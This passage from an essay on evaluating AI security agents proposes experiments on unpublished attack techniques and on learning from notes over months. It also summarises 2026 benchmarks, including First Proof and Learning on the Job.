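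For missed dangers, only real dangers count towards $n$. If one alert in 20 is real, getting 72 real attacks takes 1,440 alerts, and the share of real alerts is usually far lower. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests models on a live log system, reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. The experiment usually needs fewer cases if every group judges the same flaws, but more if several flaws share a cause. It also needs enough people, because three residents may not represent residents in general, however many flaws they judge.

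### Techniques that nobody has published

The hospital experiment would not answer the best objection Ptacek heard, that agents may be unable to reproduce attack techniques known only to a few people. To test this, researchers would need some of those people to each deposit a description of an unpublished technique with an independent organisation, which would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that nobody could alter the description unnoticed. Models and experts who don't know the technique would then receive a program vulnerable to it and try to produce a working attack, with the same tools and time. The description would go to the program's maker straight after the test, and to the public once a fix was available.

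The models should attempt each program under three conditions. In the first they get only the source code, in the second they can also run and experiment on the program, and in the third they also get the description of the technique. If larger models increasingly succeed from the code alone, that favours scale. If they succeed only when they can experiment, that favours machine experience. A model that succeeds only with the description can carry out the technique but could not discover it. If the experts who don't know the technique fail too, a model's failure is no evidence that security experience in general is irreplaceable.

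Mathematicians have run a similar test. For *First Proof* (2026), they posed research questions whose answers they had found but not published, and put the answers online in encrypted form, to be decrypted about a week later. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) added stricter controls. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data, and they described in advance what was new about their proofs. The organisers ran every test themselves, and at least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

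Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. One solution took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees, but no system made substantial progress on one geometry problem. The organisers had already tried all ten problems on several other models, which solved none, so the score may understate how well AI systems do on unpublished problems. But the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published earlier. A security version of the test would therefore need experts to rate beforehand how much each technique differs from published work.

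The main difficulty would be obtaining the techniques. A mathematician loses little by waiting a few months to publish, but an attack technique can lose most of its value once the program's maker knows about it, so owners might offer only their least valuable techniques. No security test of this kind seems to exist yet, although Wang and colleagues suggest testing on undisclosed flaws as future work.

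### Improvement over months in one organisation

To find out whether a model gains experience at work, an organisation could run two copies of it for a year and send each incoming alert to one of them at random. Both would have the same documents, but only one would keep notes on the cases it had handled. Every month, both would judge new cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew. If only the copy with notes improved, it would have learned something that the documents didn't contain. A newer model without notes could join halfway through, so that the researchers could compare the effect of a better model with the effect of six months' experience. New recruits could take the same monthly test.

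The model should receive feedback only when the organisation normally would. At the end of the year, the researchers could move the copy with notes to another organisation. Any advantage it kept there would come from general skill, and the rest would have come from local knowledge.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports a short version of this experiment, on customer service at a simulated bank. The agents could search about 700 policy documents and attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Some agents also kept notes. After each task, some of these note-keeping agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while the others also learned the correct actions if they had failed.

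| Model | Documents only (%) | Notes, told success or failure (%) | Notes, told correct actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 |

Experience therefore provided something the documents did not. With notes written by Sonnet 5, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Sonnet 5 did without notes. On this test, Sonnet 5's recorded experience was apparently enough to make up for the difference between the two models.

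But the agents improved only at tasks they had already attempted. They tried every task once before repeating any, so late in the first round they had notes from most of the other tasks. Even so, their first attempts went no better than those of agents without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks have little in common. An analyst's experience is valuable largely because it helps with cases that are similar but not identical to earlier ones, and this test hardly measured that. The feedback was also immediate and always correct, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

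Other tests cover longer jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 specialists helped to build, gives agents professional tasks with five levels, where later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated workplace learn from past experience, and its best model succeeded 35 per cent of the time. These scores show that long jobs are still difficult, but an agent can fail a late task because it learned nothing or because the task was too hard anyway. Comparing the agent with a copy that kept no notes would help to distinguish these causes.

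The longest relevant study in real security teams examined how people use a model. Singh and colleagues, as cited by Hahn and colleagues, followed 45 analysts for ten months and found that they used GPT-4 mainly for help interpreting commands, scripts and system data, and seldom to make decisions for them.
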